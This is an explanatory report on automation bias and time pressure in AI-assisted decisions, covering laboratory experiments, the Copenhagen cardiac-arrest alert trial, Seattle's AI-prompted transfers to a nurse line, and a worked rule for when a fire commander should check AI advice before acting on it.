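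Time pressure seemed to make these errors bigger. When the experts went wrong with the AI, their estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. But this difference could easily be due to chance, since each average covers 19 cases and the errors varied widely within each group. Rosbach and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference.

The firmer finding concerns all the images, including those on which the AI was right. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as the distance an expert had moved from the first estimate, as a share of that distance plus the distance still separating the expert from the AI:

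reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The reliance score measures how far a person moves towards the AI's advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. Someone who first said 20%, saw the AI say 60% and settled on 30% has moved 10 of the 40 points, a score of 0.25. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference too consistent across the experts to put down to chance. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) report in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an earlier and shorter account of the same experiment, that reliance rose from 0.58 to 0.65 in the cases where wrong advice had overturned a correct judgement.

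The countdown made experts rely on the AI somewhat more, which was not necessarily a mistake. Experts working alone missed the correct answer by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2 points, respectively. Hurried experts with a flawed AI were therefore slightly more accurate than unhurried experts without one.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found something similar among online workers. The workers played doctors and had to deduce the best medicine for each sick alien from its symptoms and its own set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Time pressure came from a clock for the whole session and another that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. Workers could run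 over, but the numbers turned red and went negative.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues found no clear rise in over-reliance, which they defined as giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best. But people who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after it was removed, which made the blocks without it a poor comparison. The second experiment therefore assigned each of 316 people to a single condition.

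| Help from the AI | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Over-reliance, no clock | Over-reliance, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When the advice appeared along with the puzzle, time pressure raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%, the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that it makes people copy bad advice. Yet the scores of people with the AI barely fell, while the scores of people without it fell much more. This is because the AI's answers alone would have scored 70% on these puzzles, compared with 51% for hurried people without help, so anyone who couldn't finish the reasoning in time did better to copy the AI.

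People who defer more to an AI under time pressure may be right to do so, rather than over-relying on it. Time pressure weakens their own judgement, so the right amount of deference goes up, at least when haste doesn't also make the AI less accurate. A commander can't assume the AI is as accurate as usual when it is working from two minutes of sensor data. A measure of over-reliance that looks only at the occasions when the AI was wrong will miss any benefit of deference and always make it look bad.

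People also differed in how much they copied the AI. Those who copied its poor answers early in the session mostly kept doing so, and as a group they did no better than the AI alone. People who copied less did better than both the AI and people working unaided, with or without time pressure. Personality questionnaires given at the start hardly predicted which group a person would fall into.

Other kinds of pressure complicate the findings further. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The AI was wrong on half the reviews. Correct answers earned a 50-cent bonus, but one condition also deducted 80 cents for a mistake, and another paid the bonus only for answers given within 30 seconds.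 Some workers saw only the verdict, while others also saw either the words that had most influenced it or an explanation written by ChatGPT.

Workers threatened with losing money took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer over the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. The threat led them to accept more of the corrections they needed when the explanation highlighted the influential words, but fewer when ChatGPT wrote the explanation.

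The time limit lowered accuracy. Workers rushed, using about 20 of their 30 seconds, and when there was an explanation to read, they became worse both at accepting right advice and at resisting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith attribute this to heavier reliance on the AI, and one worker admitted that they "just went with it" on the timed reviews. But heavier reliance should have made people accept more of the right advice, so getting worse at both looks more like careless choosing. In the statistical models, time pressure predicted accuracy but did not predict either measure of reliance.

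The task may also have been poorly suited to testing how well people judge advice. People can tell genuine reviews from fake ones only about 55% of the time, so the workers were close to guessing when they judged advice from an AI that was right half the time.

### Trauma teams and army cadets

The experiment closest to emergency response involved 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other providers trained in trauma care. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) played them recorded reports on 12 injured children, like those an ambulance crew and a bedside examiner might give. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or one of several other procedures.

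For three children, they had no AI. For another three, a display gathered the vital signs and examination findings as the report went along. For the remaining six, the display also recommended for or against a transfusion and brain surgery, and a quarter of those recommendations were wrong. The researchers scripted the AI's output to control its mistakes, and placed the mistakes in borderline cases to make them believable.

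Participants decided correctly about 56% of the time without the AI and roughly two-thirds of the time with its recommendations. Displaying findings alone brought no clear improvement. Mastrianni and colleagues couldn't detect any difference in accuracy between cases with right recommendations and cases with wrong ones. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because the recommendation appeared only when the report had finished, and in about a third of cases the participant had already answered and gone on to the next child.

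Everyone in this experiment had a time limit, so it can't show what effect the limit had. It does show experienced people making hypothetical life-and-death choices at roughly the speed of a real emergency, usually before the AI gave its advice.

Of the groups studied in this way, military officers are probably the most similar to incident commanders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

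The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. This information made little difference to the public. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, members of the public switched from their own answer to a wrong one 9% of the time.

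Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets more discerning, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets may simply have been better at identifying aircraft, which would have given them less reason to change their answers. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve. If this accounts for most of the difference, a fire department would do better to train officers in reading smoke before training them in AI. Like the trauma experiment, this one had no untimed version of the main task.

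### Why people over-rely

The simplest explanation is that people check less, because checking takes effort and an AI's answer lets them skip it. The students in the 1999 flying task missed events plainly visible on their gauges because they had stopped reading the gauges and started waiting for the aid. Romeo and Conti (2025) lean towards this explanation in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, their review of 35 studies with almost 20,000 participants. They cite earlier work in which people trusted a system more readily the harder its output was to verify, and an experiment on hiring decisions in which warning people about possible AI errors made them check more. A commander outside a building can't see the basement or feel the heat on the second floor, so the AI's advice is very hard to verify.

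Reduced checking can't fully explain how time pressure affects reliance, though. If it did, less time should increase reliance no matter when the advice arrives, but the trauma providers mostly kept their own answers.

Anchoring, the tendency to fix on the first piece of information and adjust too little when more arrives, explains that better. Adjusting takes time, so hurried people should stay closer to their starting point, whether that is the AI's advice or their own answer. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments that fit this explanation. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues had people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more willing to give up their own answer for the AI's.

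The second of those results is in some dispute. Swaroop and colleagues also report that less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance in Cao's experiment, but Romeo and Conti describe it as strengthening the AI's influence. Results from Swaroop's own workers don't settle the question either. If less time to reconsider reduces reliance, time pressure should have made workers who answered before seeing the advice keep their answers, but their over-reliance rose slightly, if at all.

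*Dispatch information affects diagnosis in paramedics* provides some support from outside the usual laboratory population, though it did not involve AI. Paramedics and students read about a patient after receiving different information from the dispatcher. When that information suggested a heart problem, 85% diagnosed acute coronary syndrome (a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart), compared with 74% when it suggested something else. The gap was much wider among those with more than 14 years' experience, at 94% compared with 67%.

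That last figure should worry anyone who expects experienced officers to resist a bad first impression. Rosbach's more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and most studies in Romeo and Conti's review also found that expertise protects people. But the protection is only partial. In one of those studies, wrong AI scores cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%, and of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. Experience may help people doubt a machine but also make them quicker to recognise a familiar pattern once someone has suggested it, which would reconcile these findings with the paramedics' results. Klein's model of how commanders decide would predict this, but no experiment has tested it with AI advice.

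Rosbach and colleagues count any systematic movement towards the AI's estimate as anchoring, but they also cite work suggesting that moving about halfway towards independent advice is usually rational. Their experts moved about halfway. This looks like a bias because the experts also moved, though less, towards estimates that were worse than their own.

A third possibility is that people hand over responsibility along with the decision. If the AI said "withdraw", they can see the withdrawal as partly the AI's doing. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In the 1998 study, pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more carefully, but the researchers couldn't produce that feeling by telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance. Stressing responsibility also failed to increase checking in the hiring experiment. The trauma providers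 worried instead that they could face legal trouble or lose their colleagues' trust if they ignored the AI. None of these experiments tested whether time pressure makes people more eager to pass on the blame.

There is better evidence that people trust a system more when it has been accurate in the past. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first. Ten workers in Haduong and Smith's study said they had come to rely on the AI because it agreed with their first few judgements. The AI was right only half the time, and nobody had told the workers whether those judgements were correct.

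Users can catch a smaller share of an AI's errors when the AI is more accurate. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and its users, who have learned to be wary, catch half the errors, so ten get through. If a better AI is wrong in only 2 cases but its users have stopped checking, both errors get through. The better system still does far less harm, but nobody at the incident will notice either error when it happens. A department therefore cannot tell how vigilant its commanders are from how smoothly things usually go.

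None of the four explanations covers everything. Past accuracy probably sets how much people trust a system before an emergency, and haste then leaves them less time to look for reasons to doubt it. Hurried people also often ignore an AI, and only anchoring predicts when they will.

### Rejecting good advice

In the trauma experiment, participants usually kept an answer they had chosen before the AI's recommendation appeared. In 66 cases, a participant had chosen the wrong answer before a correct recommendation appeared and was still there to see it. They corrected themselves in 15 of these cases and kept the wrong answer in 51. In another 31 cases, a participant had chosen the right answer before a wrong recommendation appeared, and only 2 switched.

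Some of the 35 participants may not have read the AI's advice. But 12 said they had ignored it, and several complained that the advice lacked nuance or that they knew nothing about how the system had been trained. Others found even a mistaken recommendation useful because it made them stop and think. Rosbach's pathologists were also reluctant to change their judgments, whether the AI was right or wrong.

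Ignoring good advice in an emergency can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

People usually learn to ignore a machine because of its false alarms. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, students carried out a demanding task while alarms went off, and most matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter. Romeo and Conti note that the first failure is particularly damaging to trust.

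This is hard to avoid when the danger is rare, even with good sensors. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 building fires involve a roof about to collapse. A warning system catches 19 of them and raises false alarms at 49 (5%) of the other 980 fires, so only 19 of its 68 warnings, or about 28%, are real. An officer who has heard a dozen warnings will have good reason to think the next is probably false. Leaving the roof may still be the right choice, because being caught in a real collapse is so much worse than withdrawing unnecessarily. But students in Bliss's experiment didn't seem to reason that way about alarms, and a tired captain may not either.

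Romeo and Conti report an experiment in which people found it harder to notice when an AI missed a target than when it flagged something harmless. People know about false alarms, which annoy them and lower their trust, but misses often go unnoticed and so leave trust intact. A system tuned to avoid annoying its users with false alarms will therefore tend to earn more trust than it deserves.

### From the laboratory to the command post

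A ten-second countdown over a microscope image is a poor match for the time pressure of a fire. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch with their own field, where pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than a time limit on each. An incident commander has minutes, sometimes hours, but spends them coordinating people and piecing together fragmentary reports, as Kern and colleagues describe, so the pressure comes more from mental load than from a deadline. Romeo and Conti's review treats load as one of the main causes of over-reliance. Laboratory experiments that give people one task and no interruptions may therefore understate the problem.

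A longer incident should also help because commanders can see the results of their decisions. A commander who accepts poor advice at 14:20 can see by 14:30 that the smoke is getting worse, whereas the pathologists and online workers had no such feedback. But Swaroop's workers kept hurrying after the clocks disappeared. If commanders do the same, an officer who starts by accepting recommendations at a glance may still do so in the third hour, when there is plenty of time to read them.

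There is some evidence that real stakes make people more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people asked for an AI's advice much less often when money depended on their answers, and were readier to withhold judgement. But a small bonus or fine is a poor guide to how people would act when they fear for a crew's lives, and a commander can't withhold judgement for long while a building burns. By contrast, Romeo and Conti describe an experiment on imperfect warning systems in which people who believed they were in a high-risk situation trusted the system more, especially when their workload was high.

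Nearly all of this research tested people alone. But in a 2001 study of professional aircrews, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that automation bias was as persistent in two-person crews as in pilots flying solo. An emergency team has more people and more to disagree about, though also a steeper authority gradient. One of the trauma participants, a surgical resident, suggested that an AI's advice might carry authority over a junior doctor: "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". The resident assumed that the AI had learned from the best standard of care, while admitting to having no idea how accurate it was.

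The size of these effects will almost certainly differ in emergency response. They depend on how good the AI is compared with the person, and the experiments used advice that was wrong between a quarter and half of the time, far more often than any department should tolerate. Researchers quoted in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) argue for this reason that organisations must evaluate an AI and its users together, under good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Trials of AI prompts in emergency call centres come closer to that because they involve dispatchers handling real calls.

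The importance of what comes first is the finding most likely to hold at a fire. It appears, with some exceptions, among laypeople, doctors and paramedics, and it fits the field research on commanders, who are easier to sway before they commit to a plan than after.

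## AI prompts in emergency call centres: a trial and a deployment

Emergency call centres have used AI prompts on real calls for several years, so they offer some of the most direct evidence of how emergency staff respond to an AI's advice. Dispatchers in both Copenhagen and Seattle were free to ignore the AI. In Copenhagen, a randomised trial found that alerts about cardiac arrest barely changed what dispatchers did. In Seattle, the fire department introduced prompts suggesting that dispatchers transfer some callers to a nurse, and transfers rose by about a third.

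Unlike an incident commander, a dispatcher deals with one caller at a time and has no crews inside a burning building, so applying these cases to the fireground takes some inference.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions before an ambulance can arrive, and a bystander may need the dispatcher's instructions to give them. The dispatcher first has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what a frightened caller says. Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training for the job, and they handle about 130,000 emergency calls a year.

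Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that transcribed emergency calls as they happened and estimated, every second, the probability that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor-staffed vehicle immediately.

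The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The servers were too small, so the software processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls received. It flagged 5,847 of these as suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of the flagged calls either to a group in which the dispatcher saw the alert or to one in which the software recorded the alert but didn't show it. They then removed the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

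| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

None of these differences is larger than chance could easily produce. Survival was not among the trial's outcomes.

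Yet the software detected 85.0% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests among the 169,049 calls, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. It also raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of the calls it flagged were real cardiac arrests, compared with 55.8% of the calls that dispatchers judged to be one.

### Why accurate alerts changed so little

An alert can only improve recognition if the dispatcher would otherwise have missed the arrest, and the trial contained few such calls. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that the software and the dispatchers missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer. When the software detected an arrest, the dispatcher usually recognised it too. Dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of arrests, so even if dispatchers had followed every alert, the rate could have risen by only 9.5 percentage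 points. Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, more than the alerts could have achieved, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the alert group without the alerts. They missed 22. The alerts may have helped dispatchers recognise about eight more arrests, or none, since a difference of eight could be chance. In the 22 missed arrests, a correct alert was on the screen at some point and the dispatcher still didn't recognise the arrest. The trauma providers who had already chosen a wrong answer were about as hard to persuade.

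The alerts didn't speed dispatchers up either. On average, an alert appeared about 83 seconds into the call, and the dispatcher recognised the arrest 20 seconds later. When the software hid the alert, the same gap was 22 seconds. Dispatchers may have ignored the alerts. Or they may have responded by asking another question, such as whether the patient was breathing normally, and taken as long to get the answer as they would have taken to recognise the arrest without an alert. The published times don't show which happened.

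Checking first would have been reasonable, because roughly four out of five alerts were false. The students in Bliss's experiment responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine, and a dispatcher who did the same would ignore most of these alerts. But the false alarms were less wasteful than they sound, because in almost two-thirds of them the patient received the full cardiac arrest response anyway. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that obeying every alert in both groups would have added 1,519 ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%, and led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests. This is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognised. A service with spare ambulances might accept this, but in a stretched one the extra dispatches could delay help for someone else.

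Nobody has established why the dispatchers didn't act on more of the alerts. Hildt found no study of the question but considers poor training and low trust plausible, and suggests that the alerts were harder to trust because they came without an explanation. Dispatchers could not tell which of the caller's words had triggered an alert. Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have taught dispatchers more about the system. They also note that the same dispatchers handled both kinds of call, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would have made the alerts look less useful than they were.

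The trial also leaves out commission errors, the half of automation bias in which a dispatcher accepts a wrong alert, because the researchers removed the false alarms. They report what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, but don't compare how the two groups handled calls with false alerts. The result is therefore evidence that dispatchers made little use of correct advice, but it doesn't show whether they resisted bad advice.

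Some later summaries make the trial sound more favourable than it was. Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, cite the 93.1% and 90.5% as validation of live AI support, without mentioning that the difference was not statistically significant. They also describe two other studies of cardiac arrest calls. In 108,607 recorded calls from Copenhagen, software detected 84.1% of arrests and dispatchers 72.5%. In a study of 851 arrests, software identified 36% within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers. Both studies compare software with dispatchers, so they don't show how dispatchers will act when they have the software.

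Puticiu and colleagues also describe a system in central Taiwan that reads heart tracings from ambulances. It cut the time to get a reading from 113 seconds to 37. The crews were presumably waiting for an answer, so the AI could save time without changing anyone's mind.

Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2018, and a current system might well detect more arrests than the Copenhagen software did, with fewer false alarms. Its accuracy and its effect on dispatchers would still have to be measured on live calls.

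### Nurse-line prompts in Seattle

In February 2022, the Seattle Fire Department began sending some 911 callers with less urgent medical problems to a nurse line run by American Medical Response (AMR), its ambulance contractor (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). The nurses, who work in Texas, can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the department also changed AMR's contract that year. AMR generally faced penalties if its ambulances arrived late, but the new terms exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from the time standards and the city's tracking.

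In a Seattle Times investigation, *Report finds Seattle 911 calls monitored by AI without public disclosure*, Beekman (2026) reports that the department started working with Corti, a Danish company, before the pandemic. Corti first tested whether its software could detect cardiac arrest in Seattle's calls. The department then used the software to check completed calls, because human reviewers could only get through a small percentage of them. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, also co-authored the Copenhagen trial.

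Live prompts began in December 2023 and served a different purpose. The software analyses every 911 medical call and, when it classifies one as suitable for the nurse line, shows the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer. The department says dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" over each call and are not penalised for ignoring a prompt.

Transfers to the nurse line increased. In an August 2024 press release, Corti quoted Sayre as crediting its technology and prompts for "over 50 percent more referrals". A department spokesperson told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase was 32%. Beekman's report gives neither the dates being compared nor the number of calls, so it is hard to tell why the two figures differ so much.

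Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. According to a report on a 2025 symposium where he spoke, that didn't happen. Transfers can rise a lot overall without becoming more consistent. Suppose one dispatcher had been transferring 5% of callers and another 15%. If both then made 32% more transfers, their rates would be 6.6% and 19.8%, which are further apart. It is also possible that the dispatchers who already liked the nurse line accepted most of the prompts while the others dismissed them. Swaroop's online workers differed similarly in how readily they copied an AI.

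The department had no measures to share showing whether callers were better or worse off. It paid Corti about $260,000 a year but could not provide a detailed account of the payments.

### The department's defence and its critics

The department's main defence is that a trained dispatcher makes every decision. Corti likewise says its role is to support dispatchers without overriding clinical judgement, and adds that the increase in transfers was in line with the department's protocols. The nurse line itself also has a practical benefit, since transferring a caller with a sore throat can free an ambulance for someone with chest pain. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that the department had a limited number of units and a rapidly rising call load, as KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reported.

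Most of the critics quoted by Beekman don't object to AI on emergency calls in principle. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said it wasn't clear whether the system was good or bad, and wanted much more information. Ryan Calo, a law professor there, argued that anyone wrongly routed out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. Callers can't exercise that right if they don't know about the AI. The department never told them about it directly, and its *2023 annual report* mentioned only a new AI component that would route calls more quickly.

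Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a non-profit, thought it important that a human makes the final decision, and warned that incentives to agree with the AI could erode this. Seattle's dispatchers face no formal penalty for disagreeing. But their department set up the nurse line to relieve its crews, and its medical director publicly welcomed the rise in transfers, so they could easily work out which answer their employer prefers. It is not known whether this affected any of their decisions.

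The best-known case of harm on the nurse line happened in 2022, the year before the live AI prompts began. Pamela Hogan, who was 71, called 911, was transferred to the nurses and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026. Her death is evidence about the nurse line and its lack of time standards, not about the AI, but it does show what can happen when a dispatcher transfers a caller by mistake, with or without an AI prompt.

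The council's public safety committee questioned the department in September 2026. Scoggins repeated that the dispatcher makes the choice, and councilmember Rob Saka said he was glad that humans remained in the loop. Officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the programme but did not immediately give details. Sayre is a professor at the same university, so the evaluation's independence will depend on who carries it out. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, said his main aim was better oversight of the ambulances that nurses order. AMR had signed a new five-year contract the year before and would have to agree to any change made before it expires.

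A different Corti product received a more formal review. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers a trial of software that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the software before switching it on, and patients can refuse. When Beekman published his investigation in June, the city had not assessed the live 911 prompts under its surveillance ordinance, though those prompts can affect whether an ambulance comes.

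In November, the Seattle Times reported that a technology officer in the city government had warned the department in 2019 about the risk of bias. The Daily Chronicle's reprint of the story, *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), says she recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, and that almost nothing came of them. Her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), and experts called for the department to suspend the system until it had completed a public evaluation. Hildt notes that the software used in Copenhagen had limitations with callers who had accents or dialects or who didn't speak Danish, which gives the concern about accents some basis. No published figures show whether Seattle's prompts work differently for such callers.

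### Similar authority, different influence

The AI's formal role was almost the same in both cities. It made recommendations to dispatchers, who made the decisions. But it seems to have had much more influence in Seattle.

The difference may come from what dispatchers had to do when they accepted the advice. A Copenhagen dispatcher who accepted an alert had to send a doctor's vehicle and prepare to coach a stranger through CPR, even though most of the software's alerts were wrong. A Seattle dispatcher who accepted a prompt handed the call to someone else, as department policy encouraged. People may find it easier to accept advice that shortens their work and pleases their employer. If so, a rule that staff may freely reject the AI's advice protects them least when the advice is convenient. This is a guess from two cases, and the software, the decisions and the countries all differed.

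The evidence from Seattle is also much weaker. Copenhagen had a comparison group handling the same kind of call in the same months, so other changes in the service should have affected both groups equally. Seattle has only a reported increase, with no comparison group. If the 32% refers to the number of transfers and not to the share of callers transferred, some of it may reflect the rising call load. A 10% rise in suitable calls would produce 10% more transfers even if dispatchers ignored the prompts. Dispatchers may also have grown more used to the nurse line, or supervisors may have encouraged them to use it.

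Even if the prompts caused the whole increase, the change might have been an improvement. Suppose transfers rose from 1,000 to 1,320. The extra 320 callers might all have had minor problems, for which a nurse's advice was quicker and more useful than a ride to hospital. Or ten of them might have been seriously ill and waited hours for an ambulance. The increase would be 32% in both cases. To distinguish between these cases, the department would need to know what happened to the callers, including how many of those transferred later needed an ambulance and how long it took to arrive. It would also need to know how often dispatchers followed wrong prompts, which is a separate measurement problem.

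The harm a wrong prompt can do also differs between the two systems. Copenhagen's software could only prompt a dispatcher to do more for a patient, so following a false alert wasted an ambulance trip. In Seattle, the prompts are to do less, and following a wrong one can leave a sick person waiting. Dispatchers are also unlikely to find out when this happens. Scoggins told the committee that once callers go to the nurse line, "they are now out of our system", and the city doesn't track their ambulances. A dispatcher could therefore follow bad prompts for years without seeing a reason to doubt them.

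Sayre nevertheless told the 2025 symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work", and that the next step was to turn it on for higher-acuity calls (those from sicker patients). An increase in transfers shows that the software can run on live calls and that dispatchers may act on its prompts, but not that they are right to do so. With sicker patients, there would be less time to correct a mistake.

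## Deciding when to follow the AI and when to check first

Anyone who receives an AI's advice in an emergency can act on it at once or take time to check it first. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody at the scene knows for certain which advice is right, so a department has to work with probabilities, and it can do most of that work before the incident.

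### The check-first rule

Let p be the chance that a recommendation is right, and H the harm of following it when it is wrong. A commander who always follows recommendations without checking causes an average harm of (1 − p)H per recommendation.

Checking takes t minutes, and each minute of delay does harm d, so the delay costs dt. The check catches an error with probability c, which means that some wrong advice still gets through. The check can also mislead the commander into rejecting good advice. Let f be the chance of that happening when the advice is right, and R the harm it does. The average harm of checking first is then:

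dt + (1 − c)(1 − p)H + pfR

Checking is the better policy when this total is smaller than (1 − p)H, which simplifies to:

c(1 − p)H > dt + pfR

The left side is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is the harm that it causes.

Suppose a furniture shop is on fire and the AI recommends moving the only hose crew from the front to the back, where heat readings are climbing. If the readings are wrong, the fire will spread through the undefended front, which the department scores as 20 points of harm (H). The commander can first send an officer to check the back, which takes two minutes (t) and catches 60% of errors (c). Each minute of delay adds half a point of harm (d). When the advice is right, there is a 5% chance that the officer will wrongly report that the back looks fine (f), and rejecting good advice does 5 points of harm (R). All these numbers are invented.

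| Chance the advice is right (p) | Harm the check prevents | Harm the check causes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.225 | Act |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Check |

Only the ratios between scores matter, so a point can be any size. Chiefs who find it strange to score a fire in points can instead ask how many minutes of delay would be as bad as losing the front of the shop, which is 40 in this example.

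At p = 0.9 the choice hardly matters, because acting causes an average of 2 points of harm and checking causes 2.025. At p = 0.8 checking is better, causing an average of 2.8 points of harm compared with 4 for acting. The two policies cause equal harm on average when p = (cH − dt) ÷ (cH + fR), which is just under 0.9 here.

That break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. If the wrong move would endanger people at the front and H rises to 100, checking first is better unless the AI is right more than about 98% of the time. If an officer is at the back and can answer by radio in 15 seconds, checking is better until the AI is right about 97% of the time. Posting someone where they can answer quickly may therefore help more than improving the AI. But if each minute of delay loses 6 points, a two-minute check is never better, however bad the AI's advice is.

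A 5% chance of rejecting good advice may be optimistic, because the trauma providers described earlier usually kept a wrong answer when a correct recommendation contradicted it. At p = 0.8, checking at the furniture shop stops being worthwhile once f exceeds 0.35. A commander who "checks" by consulting an opinion they have already formed could easily exceed that threshold, whereas an officer who walks round the building brings back new information.

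The rule only compares following the AI's advice with checking it first. A commander can also ignore the AI, which is best when the commander's own judgement is more reliable than the advice and there is no time to compare them. The rule also assumes that a commander who catches an error then does the right thing, which favours checking.

### Estimating p for each type of decision

An AI's overall accuracy is a poor value for p. Suppose an AI makes 80 recommendations about water supply and is right on 95% of them, and makes 20 about structural collapse and is right on 70%. It is right on 90% overall, so a department using that figure in the example above would act on every recommendation without checking. If the department used a separate figure for each subject, it would still act on the water advice but would check the collapse advice, where checking prevents 3.6 points of harm and causes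 less than 1.2.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, similarly found enough variation in performance to recommend choosing a model for the intended use rather than for its general performance, at least where knowledge is important.

Separate estimates need many cases. If an AI has been right in 45 out of 50 past incidents, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. That range includes both answers in the worked example. When the estimate is this uncertain and a mistake could kill someone, using the low end of the range is safer.

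The AI's advice is probably less reliable in unusual incidents, because the AI has had fewer similar cases to learn from and the department has had fewer to test it on. If only 5% of the test incidents involved lithium-ion batteries, an overall score of 90% is very weak evidence of how well the AI handles battery fires. Commanders may also ask for advice mainly when they are puzzled, which would give the AI harder cases in use than it had in testing.

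But c falls in the same incidents, because a commander who has never seen a battery fire is less able to recognise bad advice about one. Suppose p drops to 0.7 and c to 0.2. Checking at the furniture shop would then prevent 1.2 points of harm and cause 1.175, so it would barely be worth doing, and the commander would do better to call someone who knows about batteries.

The probability that the AI's advice is right also depends on whether the commander agrees with it. Suppose there are two options, the AI picks the better one 90% of the time and the commander 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The advice is then right about 97% of the time when they agree, but only about 69% of the time when they disagree, because the AI alone is right in 18% of all cases (0.9 × 0.2) and the commander alone in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). The commander in the example should therefore act when the two agree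 and check when they disagree.

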